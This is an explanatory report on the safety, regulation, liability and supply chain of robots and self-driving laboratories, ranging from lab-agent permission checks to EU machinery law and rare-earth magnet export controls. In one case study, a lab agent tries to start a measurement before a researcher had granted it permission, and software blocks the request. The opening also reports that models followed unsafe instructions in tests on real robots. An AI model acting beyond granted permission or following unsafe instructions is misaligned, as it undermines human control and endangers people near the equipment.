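Bai and colleagues used some simpler safeguards on real equipment. They limited the arm's speed, and force sensors stopped it after unexpected contact. Their system also stored a digital fingerprint of the reviewed pipetting program and rejected any version that didn't match it. They warn that safeguards must not rely on a model to refuse unsafe instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models have followed such instructions in tests on real robots.

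### An agent with limited authority

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested a set of checks on a working instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules in it. People prepared 28 wells, most with different conditions for making a dye. An agent chose the order in which to measure them and interpreted the results.

Before the measurements, the agent drafted limits on the method, the sample volume, the number of injections into the instrument and the wells it could use. A researcher approved the limits and, as a separate step, switched on the agent's permission to act. Each request then went through four stages:

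1. Software around the agent checked that the permission was on, that nobody had activated the emergency stop and that the request was within the limits. A request for twice the approved sample volume would fail here.
2. The laboratory's server checked that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project.
3. A program on the instrument's computer checked that the method was approved, the instrument was free and the queue had room.
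4. After submission, the system checked that the measurement had launched properly.

The agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and the checks refused or delayed 12 of them. In one case, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on permission, then posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 were routine conflicts, such as duplicate requests, a busy instrument and a full queue. The agent submitted 13 wells during the longest period without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable failures. Its ranking of the ingredients matched a separate analysis by ordinary software.

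The test also exposed a way around the limits. About 20 minutes after approving them, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went into the database without going through the approval step. Nobody tested the emergency stop. The checks don't assess chemical hazards, so a dangerous mixture could pass all four stages if a person had approved it. The test is good evidence that software can keep an agent within its permissions, but it shows little about preventing chemical accidents.

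Because the agent had measured every well, Liu and colleagues could use the stored data to test its choices under tighter limits on injections. The agent typically reached the best well on about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the only run that allowed 28 injections, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well on the 21st. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimization, which might have performed equally well.

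### Screening customers and orders

Some laboratories accept experiments over the internet. Ginkgo opened such a service in March 2026, with runs starting at $39, according to Scientific American. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, quoted in Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), worries that AI will let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. Turner, of the University of Virginia, argues that oversight of AI-run biology is not keeping pace. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that its results may have implications for biosecurity.

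A remote laboratory can screen both its customers and their orders. Staff confirm each customer's identity, employer and reason for the work. Software compares the order's materials and intended product with lists of controlled or hazardous substances, and an expert reviews uncertain cases. The two checks complement each other, because someone may steal a trusted customer's account and an unknown customer may have a harmless order. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry system that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals before it plans an experiment.

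Lists of hazards can't include those that nobody has identified yet, so an expert also needs to consider the purpose of the whole project. False alarms add to the experts' work. If screening flags 1% of 10,000 harmless orders, they have 100 of them to review.

A laboratory can screen experiments more easily when it limits the reagents and procedures an AI can use. GPT-5 could only combine reagents from Ginkgo's list, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written. Agents that invent procedures and make new equipment can do many more things, and the laboratory has to screen all of them. The flexibility that Bai and colleagues want would therefore make misuse harder to prevent.

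### Closed rooms and late-night repairs

Laboratories have safety advantages over roads and homes. At Ginkgo, glass encloses each robot and a track carries samples between them. The quantities are often small. A full 384-well plate with 20 microliters per well holds less than 8 milliliters. Operators can also list the permitted materials, volumes and temperatures far more completely than a carmaker can list what may appear on a road.

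A person often has time to approve an action, too. Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes per measurement in their simulated tests. But some processes are too fast for that. *Safe-SDL* describes a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvins within milliseconds, so its safeguards have to be automatic. An enclosure also gives no protection from a hazardous product once someone takes the product out of the room.

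Self-driving laboratories still need a lot of human work. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that A-Lab stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that its robots can't always restart the work. An alert then goes to a sleeping graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. A-Lab detects such faults, but according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), robots in most self-driving laboratories handle objects without real-time error detection.

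At Ginkgo, people prepared the reagents, loaded the machines and improved the procedures. Early in the project, GPT-5 flagged that results from copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them, for instance to stop ingredients from settling out of the liquid. The typical variation fell to 17%.

People also have to verify the results, which can take much longer than the experiments. A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. It made its disputed compounds in 17 days, but the correction appeared more than two years after the original paper.

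## Certification, regulation and liability

In most countries, a company can release a chatbot without a regulator's permission. A company that sells a robot arm has legal duties before the sale, while customers use the arm, and after an accident, whether or not the arm contains AI.

| Stage | Dangerous machine | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker assesses hazards and adds protection | Usually no duty to assess danger to people |
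| Approval | The maker declares compliance, or an outside body examines riskier types | None for most programs |
| At work | The employer must keep the equipment safe, and inspectors can visit | Few safety inspections |
| After a defect | The maker must correct or recall the machine, and authorities can order it to | The developer usually decides when to fix it |
| After an injury | The victim can often claim from the maker without proving carelessness | Contracts often limit claims |

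The last difference is shrinking. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used for work. A European company that lost its business database to a coding agent, as PocketOS did, would still have to rely on its contract.

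### Integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system, such as a speed limiter, working correctly. Most robot standards on the subject are based on IEC 61508, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each of which sets a range for the probability of a dangerous failure.

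At level 2, a safety function in continuous use may fail dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours. For one robot that never stops, that is once every 114 to 1,140 years. For a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day, it is once every 6 to 62 days. Such a failure hurts someone only if the robot needs the limiter before anyone has repaired the limiter.

Engineers calculate the figure from the parts. For a simple chain of parts, the hourly probability of a dangerous failure is roughly

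$$(1-c)\sum_i \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the rate of dangerous failures of part $i$ and $c$ is the share that self-tests catch in time to stop the machine. Suppose a limiter has a speed sensor and a power switch that each fail dangerously twice in a million hours, and a processor that does so once. Together they fail five times in a million hours. If self-tests catch 90% of these failures, the rate falls to one in 2 million hours, which is within level 2.

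A mistake in a program's code, unlike wear in a power switch, is there from the first day and has an effect whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore gives developers methods for preventing such mistakes, including written requirements, reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement.

### Why a learned controller doesn't fit

Engineers can specify a speed limiter completely. For example, it must keep a robot's arm below 0.25 meters per second whenever a person is within 2 meters. Nobody can specify how to tidy a room as completely, so developers train a model for that task. Without a complete specification, a reviewer often can't tell which of the model's outputs are faults.

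Engineers also can't list all the ways a large network might fail, as they can for a relay. They can't list every situation the machine will meet either, according to experts on an industry panel reported in *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). The panel recommended combining several kinds of evidence instead, such as scenario tests, monitoring and clear operating limits.

Current error rates are also far too high. If a vision model misses one person in 10,000 and ten people appear each hour, it fails once in 1,000 hours. That is 1,000 times the highest rate level 2 allows. By the rule of three, showing that a model met the limit would take 3 million hours of testing without a failure, and retraining could make the result obsolete.

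An engineer at the chip designer Imagination Technologies told Semiconductor Engineering that some standards therefore exclude AI from functions that need high integrity. Standards bodies are looking for a credible way to include it in newer ones. The exclusion is sensible for a speed limit, but it also gives manufacturers less reason to install AI that could improve safety. For example, a camera model might notice a crouching worker whom a laser scanner misses, but the manufacturer can't count this toward the required safety.

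### What the main standards cover

| Standard | Scope | What it asks for | Main difficulty with learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Risk assessment, stop functions, reliable safety functions, limits on contact with people | Limits how the robot moves, but doesn't judge its choice of task |
| ISO 25785 (draft) | Industrial robots that need active control to stay upright | Requirements still in preparation | The balance controller may itself be a learned model |
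| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Protection against faults, at levels A to D | A model can make a mistake without any fault |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle functions that perform badly without a fault | A search for the conditions that cause this, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Some conditions stay unknown |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially vehicles | A safety case, independent assessment and monitoring after release | No pass mark |

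ISO 10218 has one part for the robot's maker and another for the systems integrator, because the danger depends on the tool and the workplace as well as the robot. The 2025 edition includes contact limits that ISO used to publish separately, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

ISO 26262 sets its safety levels by how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. At level D, the strictest, the target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. Driverless cars can't rely on a driver to prevent the harm, so more of their functions need a high level.

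Makers of humanoids have the fewest standards to follow. According to a guide reported in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), five ISO texts meant to cover humanoids and legged robots were all still unpublished in September. Standards are generally voluntary, but EU authorities presume that a machine complies if it follows the ones they have officially listed. Where no such standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks by current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to consider the latest state of science and technology as well.

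### Europe's machine law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. Under it, a manufacturer must identify a machine's hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove them by design where it can. It must then add protection against the rest and warn users of any remaining risk. The manufacturer then declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU.

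Most makers can make this declaration themselves, but an outside examiner, called a notified body, must assess a few listed types of product. These include machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function. If a robot's learned model chooses the movements while a conventional limiter protects people, the maker can normally declare compliance alone. The maker may need a notified body for the protective part if that part relies on a learned model.

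The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or could also include the far more common systems that finish learning beforehand. Under the narrow reading, a maker could build a trained person detector into its robot, freeze the detector and declare compliance without outside assessment. The broad reading would protect people better, since a frozen model can also miss a person, but it stretches the term's ordinary meaning.

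Self-evolving systems that operate with some autonomy have extra requirements:

- The machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space".
- It must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first requirement suits a robot that sorts brackets, but it is much harder to apply to a home humanoid sold to do whatever its owner asks, unless the maker defines the task so broadly that the limit has little effect. Designers of all machines must also try to avoid having the machine set the worker's pace, which is the likely cause of many minor injuries in robotic warehouses.

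The regulation doesn't cover all embodied AI. It excludes cars, which have their own rules, and machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. A custom rig in a self-driving laboratory might therefore be exempt, but a pipetting robot on general sale would be covered. Many household appliances are also excluded, and it isn't clear whether a humanoid robot for the home would count as a household appliance.

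If a maker has reason to believe that a machine doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the machine. Authorities can also order a recall of a machine that meets every requirement but still endangers people. The European Commission can add new types of machine to the list of those that need outside assessment. When it decides whether to do so, it must consider, among other factors, how reversible the harm would be.

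### The dispute over the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have given some of these makers a second set of duties, including rules on training data and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a maker in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

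In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028 and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person, so its emergency brake never engages. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure.

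Ståhl and Romani are right that nobody knows the final wording. But workers haven't lost rules that were already in force, because the AI Act's requirements for AI in other products won't apply until August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation already requires records of safety decisions in self-evolving systems, so Ståhl and Romani also go too far in writing that it has no comparable duties for AI.

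The term "self-evolving" is undefined, and its meaning may matter more to the forklift driver than which law contains the rules. The AI Act classes a machine's AI as high-risk only if the machine, or the AI as a product, needs an outside assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the forklift's built-in detector could be exempt from both the outside assessment and the high-risk requirements due in 2028.

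The move also leaves a gap for companies that buy their models from suppliers. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. This duty isn't among those the Commission has to copy. Suppliers of general-purpose models must still provide documentation to companies that build on their models, but a model made only for robots may not count as general-purpose.

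### Rules for driverless vehicles

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the proposal, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a carmaker must run a safety management system and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. It must also write a safety case and report on its vehicles' performance after release. The draft sets no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Regulators therefore have to judge each company's safety case, including any overconfident assumptions in it.

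The forum adopted two versions, one for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals and one for countries such as the United States that use different systems. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives a start date of late July 2026, while The Straits Times gives January 2027, perhaps because they refer to different versions.

Waymo and Baidu were already running driverless taxis without the UN's global rules on automated driving, and countries still need their own rules on permits and traffic. A UN official therefore exaggerated the rules' effect in telling Xinhua (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026) that they break a decade-long deadlock. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, more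 modestly calls them the beginning of an evolving framework.

**United States.** Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software before release. NHTSA can investigate defects and order a recall, while states decide whether the cars may operate. California could therefore bar Waymo from freeways without waiting for a federal recall. Industrial robots do not need federal approval either. The workplace safety agency has no robot-specific standard and relies on employers' general duties, such as guarding dangerous machinery.

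**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company designated as the authorized self-driving entity is accountable for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator has duties for journeys with no responsible person on board. The government has aimed to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

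By June 2026, China's industry ministry had drafted a mandatory standard for highly automated vehicles and sent it for approval, according to Beijing Daily's *全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The standard adds uniform test scenarios and more detailed requirements for each level of automation to the UN approach. For humanoids, the emphasis so far is on growth. An executive of the Chinese robot maker Galbot told a summit in Singapore that Beijing was prioritizing large-scale deployment and commercial use (MLex, 2026).

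Some machines don't fit neatly into either vehicle law or robot law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN's experts proposed 92 amendments to vehicle rules to prepare them for automated driving, and concluded that delivery robots might need their own category.

### One injury and four companies

Suppose a robot in a European warehouse swings a crate into a worker and breaks her arm. One company built the robot, another supplied its learned model, and a systems integrator installed it for her employer. The model was updated two weeks before the accident.

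In many countries, a workplace accident scheme pays the injured worker regardless of who was at fault. The worker may also be able to claim from the companies that supplied the robot. Those companies may then dispute who among them should bear the cost, which depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|
| A brake failed | The robot's maker or the brake's supplier |
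| The speed limit was too high for a shared aisle | The integrator |
| A supervisor had switched off a scanner to save time | The employer |
| The model chose a bad movement within every set limit | Unclear |
| The update changed how the robot carries crates | Unclear |
| Staff had taught the robot this movement on site | Unclear |

The first three findings resemble ordinary machine accidents. EU law often treats a robot arm without a particular use as partly completed machinery. The integrator that builds it into a working system becomes the manufacturer of the whole installation and must assess its risks.

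Liability is harder to judge when the robot injures a worker while moving within its set limits. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but nobody has settled how often a learned model may make mistakes. If the model makes a dangerous choice once in 100,000 movements, the worker's lawyer can cite the injury as evidence of a defect, while the supplier can argue that errors are rare. The integrator may also be at fault for setting limits that allowed a blow strong enough to break an arm.

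The update raises the question of who should have retested the robot. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the definition is narrow. The change must be unplanned by the manufacturer, increase the danger and require new protective measures. A planned update doesn't qualify, even if it changes how the robot moves. Teaching the robot a new movement might not count either, if the manufacturer designed it to learn that way from staff. The integrator may not know that an update has made its risk assessment out of date.

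MLex describes responsibility as split among AI developers, robot makers, chip suppliers and operators. The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of the confusion for an injured worker, who can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage. A court can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. A maker remains liable for dangerous updates under its control. In the United States, courts haven't settled whether software on its own counts as a product, so a claim against the model supplier would be less certain.

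### The gaps critics see, and the reply

In *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed US, EU and UK policy and found large gaps. They argue that laboratories accustomed to testing materials and locks can't evaluate a robot that makes its own decisions. They also found few benchmarks for embodied AI, vague rules on monitoring after sale and unclear liability.

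Under one proposal, governments would require embodied AI systems to pass safety tests and be certified before public use, with stricter tests for riskier machines. A robotic toy, for instance, would need less testing than a driverless limousine. Each system would have a card describing its training, test results and intended setting. Robots would carry recorders that save sensor data from the minutes before an accident, and the law would name a responsible entity, as in the UK.

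Defenders of existing machinery law reply that much of this would duplicate what that law already requires. A robot can crush a hand whether a learned model or a fixed program controls it, and its maker already has to assess that danger. A second certificate would make engineers document the same brakes and force limits twice. According to the legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU cited overlap between machinery law and the AI Act as its reason for moving machinery out of the Act's direct regime.

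The reply is convincing for crushing, cutting and collisions, but much less so for errors of judgement, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Makers must consider foreseeable hazards of this kind, but no EU rule sets a test for whether the model would avoid them. Existing law is also less strict than Perlo and colleagues suggest. They describe notified bodies testing machines, but most makers can declare compliance themselves.

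Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2025. Benchmarks such as ASIMOV-2.0 now test physical judgement, though the law doesn't require a robot to pass them, and the UN rules provide for monitoring of driverless vehicles. The Machinery Regulation requires some safety data to be kept for a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. A maker can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year, although Perlo and colleagues see a contradiction between them.

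The Machinery Regulation requires that people always be able to "correct" a self-evolving machine, but Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means overriding a movement as it happens or sending an update later. The EU requirements due in 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. If those reports record whether a learned model controlled the machine, they would provide information missing from US injury records.

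Naming one responsible entity is probably the most useful of the proposals, because it would settle who is accountable for a robot without requiring a second assessment of its brakes. Perlo and colleagues also advise governments to build on existing laws, so the two sides differ mainly on how much to add. Machine law does not address some of the other concerns Perlo and colleagues raise, such as mass job losses and emotional dependence on robots.

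### What insurers can do

To get victims paid quickly, a 2018 British act requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to compensate people injured while the vehicle drives itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to work out whether a sensor or a model failed. A similar rule for robots would help people injured while visiting a home or shop, who have no workplace accident scheme to claim from.

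Insurers can also reward safer machines with lower premiums, but they need claims data to do so. Swiss Re was able to study claims from Waymo's taxis, but humanoids have no comparable public record. Li and colleagues report that insurers are increasingly asking how to evaluate machines that learn.

If an insurer has covered 100 humanoids for a year without an injury claim, the true rate could still be as high as three claims per 100 robots a year, by the rule of three. At an average of $100,000 per claim, the insurer might need to charge up to $3,000 per robot to cover injuries alone. After 10,000 robot-years without a claim, that maximum would fall to $30.

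## Parts and materials: who makes them and where supply can stop

A robot maker can have a good model, a completed safety case and an insurer, and still be unable to ship because it can't get one part. If a robot needs $n_i$ units of part $i$ and suppliers deliver $s_i$ of them, the number of robots the factory can build is

$$N = \min_i \frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

Suppose each humanoid needs 28 motors and 14 precision screws. A factory with 280,000 motors and 8,400 screws can build only 600 robots, although it has enough motors for 10,000. A cheap part with few makers can therefore hold up production more than an expensive one that many companies sell.

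### The bill of materials

McKinsey's 2026 analysis *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts of a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of this, sensors for 10% to 20%, computers for 10% to 15%, and the frame and the batteries for 5% to 10% each. According to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*, the gearbox makes up 30% to 50% of an actuator's cost. Gearboxes would then make up 12% to 30% of the cost of all the parts, or $6,000 to $15,000 for a robot with $50,000 of parts.

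Humanoids need far more actuators than other robots. VerWey counts 20 to 30 or more motors in a humanoid, six or seven in an industrial arm, and two to four drive motors in a wheeled warehouse robot. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, so a million robots would need 78 million actuators.

| Part | Share of parts cost | Leading makers or countries | How hard to replace |
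|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Within the actuators' 40–60% | Many makers, thanks to electric cars | Easy |
| Magnets | Within the actuators' share | China 90%, Japan 3%, US 3% | Hard |
| Speed reducers | 12–30% | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | Hard |
| Planetary roller screws | Within the actuators' share | SKF (Sweden) and a few Asian companies | Very hard |
| Precision bearings | Within the actuators' share | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Easy for standard types |
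| Position sensors | Within the actuators' share | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | Moderate |
| Force and touch sensors | Within the sensors' 10–20% | ATI (US), OnRobot (Denmark), start-ups | Hard |
| Cameras and lidar | Within the sensors' share | Sony (Japan) for cameras, Chinese companies for much of the lidar | Easy to moderate |
| Computers | 10–15% | Nvidia (US) | Moderate |
| Batteries | 5–10% | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Easy |

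The country percentages come from McKinsey's chart *China's humanoid robot edge*, and the last column mostly follows McKinsey's ratings of where bottlenecks are likely.

Financial analysts whom VerWey cites found that the only parts that can't yet be mass-produced are planetary roller screws, six-axis torque sensors and touch sensors. McKinsey adds magnets, some speed reducers and compact linear guides to the list of problems, probably because it also considers whether supply could keep up with rising demand.

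### Gearboxes and screws

A small electric motor turns fast but with little force. To hold a 5-kilogram box 0.6 meters from the shoulder, a robot needs about 29 newton-meters of torque (turning force), even ignoring the weight of its arm. A small motor might supply 1 newton-meter at 3,000 turns a minute. A speed reducer trades the speed for torque:

$$\tau_{\text{out}} = \eta\,R\,\tau_{\text{motor}},$$

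where $R$ is the gear ratio and $\eta$ the efficiency. With a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 80%, the joint gets 80 newton-meters at 30 turns a minute.

Many humanoid joints use a strain-wave gear, which achieves this ratio in a small space. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup. The plug bends the cup so that its outer teeth mesh with the teeth of a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

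This design is hard to manufacture. At 3,000 turns a minute, the plug bends each part of the cup 6,000 times a minute, so a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. The teeth also need to fit almost perfectly, since 0.1 degrees of play in the shoulder lets a hand 0.6 meters away move about a millimeter. New producers need special tools and measuring equipment, then must wait while customers test their gears. VerWey puts Harmonic Drive Systems' share of the market for its type of gear at 80%. In some joints, robot makers can use cycloidal gears instead, and factories can scale up production of those more easily.

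Some joints need a straight push instead of a turn, such as a knee that works like a leg muscle. A planetary roller screw provides it by surrounding a threaded shaft with smaller threaded rollers, which share the load. If the nut advances a distance $\ell$ with each turn, the force is

$$F = \frac{2\pi\,\eta\,\tau}{\ell}.$$

A roller screw that advances 5 millimeters per turn at 80% efficiency converts 1 newton-meter of motor torque into about 1,000 newtons of linear force, roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. Ball screws are cheaper and use rolling balls instead of threaded rollers. Machine tools use ball screws in large numbers, while roller screws remain a specialty product with few makers and long lead times.

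Robots are a minor business for most of these companies, which also supply carmakers and aircraft makers. VerWey warns that when demand rises in those industries, suppliers are likely to serve them before robot makers, who place small orders and all have different designs. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't build production lines for humanoid parts until orders are large and predictable, and robot makers can't place such orders while the parts are expensive.

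The German company Schaeffler is betting on future demand for robot joint actuators. The Next Web reports that it is the preferred supplier for more than half of the joint actuators used by Humanoid, a London start-up, under an agreement that runs to 2031 and covers at least a million actuators. A million would be enough for about 67,000 robots if each used 15.

### Sensors that feel

A six-axis sensor in a robot's wrist measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes. Each force slightly bends a piece of metal, and gauges attached to the metal produce six electrical signals, $v$. The sensor calculates the forces and torques, $f$, as

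$$f = Cv,$$

where $C$ is a table of 36 numbers. Small differences in machining change these numbers, so the maker has to apply known loads to every sensor and measure its response.

McKinsey found that this calibration involves little automation, and that calibration capacity limits how many sensors a company can make. Cars don't use such sensors, so robot makers can't benefit from the car industry's volumes. But it looks like companies could remove this limit by paying for more calibration stations. If each sensor takes half an hour, a station that runs 16 hours a day for 300 days a year can calibrate 9,600. Making a million robots a year with four sensors each would require about 420 stations.

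Touch sensors are harder to standardize because no design has become dominant, and many of the best come from start-ups or research groups. A robot maker that loses its supplier may have to redesign the robot's fingers. It may also have to retrain the model, since a model trained on one sensor's readings may not work with another's.

### Cameras, batteries and chips

Cameras and batteries are much easier to get. VerWey notes that Sony's cameras and CATL's batteries are good enough for many robot makers. A humanoid's battery holds 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so the cells in one 60-kilowatt-hour electric car could power 15 to 30 humanoids. Equipment from driverless cars sometimes needs adapting for robots because it can be too bulky or use too much power.

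Most humanoid makers buy an Nvidia Jetson computer to run the AI and add motor controllers from other companies. McKinsey found no shortage of these chips. But each maker has to combine them into a system that can coordinate dozens of joints safely, because nobody sells a humanoid equivalent of the standard, safety-certified controllers that run car engines. Nvidia's Halos package, which launched two months after McKinsey's analysis, may fill part of this gap.

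### From ore to a robot's shoulder

The strongest common magnets consist of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. It takes many steps to turn ore into a working joint:

1. A mine, such as Bayan Obo in northern China, digs up the ore. Workers crush it and separate the minerals that contain rare earths from the rest.
2. A chemical plant dissolves these minerals and removes unwanted material, which can be radioactive.
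3. A refinery separates the rare earths from one another, usually as oxides.
4. Another plant turns the neodymium oxide into metal by passing an electric current through molten salt.
5. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron and grinds the alloy into a fine powder. It lines up the grains in a magnetic field, presses them together and bakes the block at over 1,000 °C.
6. The magnet maker cuts the block into shape, coats it against rust and magnetizes it.
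7. A motor maker attaches the magnets to the part of the motor that spins. A robot company or its supplier then adds the speed reducer, position sensor and drive electronics.

Separation is difficult because neighboring rare earths behave almost identically. Refiners mix the dissolved metals with an oily liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than the next, let the liquids settle, and repeat. If each stage multiplies the ratio of the two elements by $\beta$, the ratio after $n$ stages is

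$$r_n = r_0\,\beta^n.$$

An equal mixture takes about 17 stages to reach a ratio of 1,000 to 1 when $\beta$ is 1.5, and about 38 when $\beta$ is 1.2. Real refineries run hundreds of tanks because they separate many elements and try to lose as little as possible.

China has a larger share of rare-earth refining and magnet production than of mining. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines about 91% and makes about 94% of the finished magnets. A new mine in another country therefore doesn't end the dependence if its ore still goes to China for refining. Similarly, The Next Web points out that an actuator assembled in Germany still contains a magnet refined in China.

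Some magnets also contain dysprosium or terbium, which help them stay magnetized when hot. This is useful in robots because a motor heats up when it holds an arm still under load. China restricts exports of both metals.

### What the export controls did

In April 2025, China began requiring an export license for each shipment of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. In May, while companies waited for licenses, China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier, and Ford shut down a plant in Chicago for a week.

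McKinsey notes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said publicly that magnet supply had affected production of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus. Musk told investors in April 2025 that China wanted assurance that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. This is good evidence that a license requirement can delay humanoid production, but weak evidence of how much, because Musk didn't say how many robots Tesla would otherwise have built.

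China's total magnet exports have since recovered. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that they reached a record in the first half of 2026, but that China was limiting shipments to the United States and, since January, to Japan. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and received none from China in four of the six months. These figures come from Japan's finance ministry, though Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presents the drop as proof that China is hard to replace.

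China can also block supplies to individual companies. On July 24, 2026, it banned exports of goods with possible military uses to 14 organizations in the EU, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). Most work in defense or optics, but one is Lafert, an Italian maker of electric motors.

China announced much broader rules in October 2025. They added five more rare earths and covered products made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or 20 cents' worth in a $200 motor. China suspended these rules for a year after a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months.

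| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licenses | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Five more rare earths, processing technology, and foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| 2024 ban on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium and antimony, used in chips and other electronics | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military users |

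Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the suspension doesn't affect the April licenses, which matter most for robot joints. A company that needs heat-resistant magnets from China still has to apply for a license.

### How many magnets robots need

Humanoids use too few magnets to cause a global shortage soon. If each robot contains 2 kilograms, a million robots would need 2,000 metric tons, about 1% of the more than 200,000 tons that factories make each year. But if only 6% of those magnets come from outside China, the same robots would need about a sixth of the non-Chinese supply. A robot maker that can't get a license would have to compete for that supply with makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons.

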